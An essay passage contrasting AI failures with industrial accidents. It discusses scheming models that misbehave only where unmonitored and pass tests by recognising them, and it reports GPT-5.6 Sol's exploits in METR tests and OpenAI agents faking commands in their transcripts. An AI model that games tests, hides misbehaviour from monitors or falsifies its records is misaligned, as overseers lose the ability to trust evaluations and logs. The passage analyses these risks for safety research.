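The analogy with accidents no longer holds if an AI system benefits from concealing what it has done. Unlike a valve, which behaves the same whether or not engineers have put a switch on its stem, a system with a goal of its own might find out which actions people monitor and misbehave only in others. Rerunning it many times would then show how it behaves under test, and it might behave well only because it had recognised the test.

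Separating bias from variance gives little protection against a scheming model. A member of the Hot Mess team argued that scheming would show up as bias, because the model would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want. Critics answered that a schemer that behaved well while researchers measured it would show only a few scattered mistakes, and so would look incoherent and friendly. Both arguments can be right, because the bias would appear only once the model acted on its goal.

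Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, that AI also improves the detection of deception, and that defences outside the model don't depend on its honesty. These are real advantages, and aircraft investigators had no equivalent of the first. But the accident record can't show whether they are enough, because none of the machines in it were trying to avoid discovery.

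Some recent AI behaviour, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits in METR's tests, falls between the two cases. Hägele and colleagues expect research on badly specified training targets, which can produce such behaviour, to become relatively more important. The OpenAI agents that faked commands in their transcripts also damaged the record that investigators would use. When a system can do this, investigators need separate sources of information that are independent of its influence as well as its faults. The operators at Three Mile Island did not have this problem, because the valve could not tamper with the thermometer on the drain pipe.
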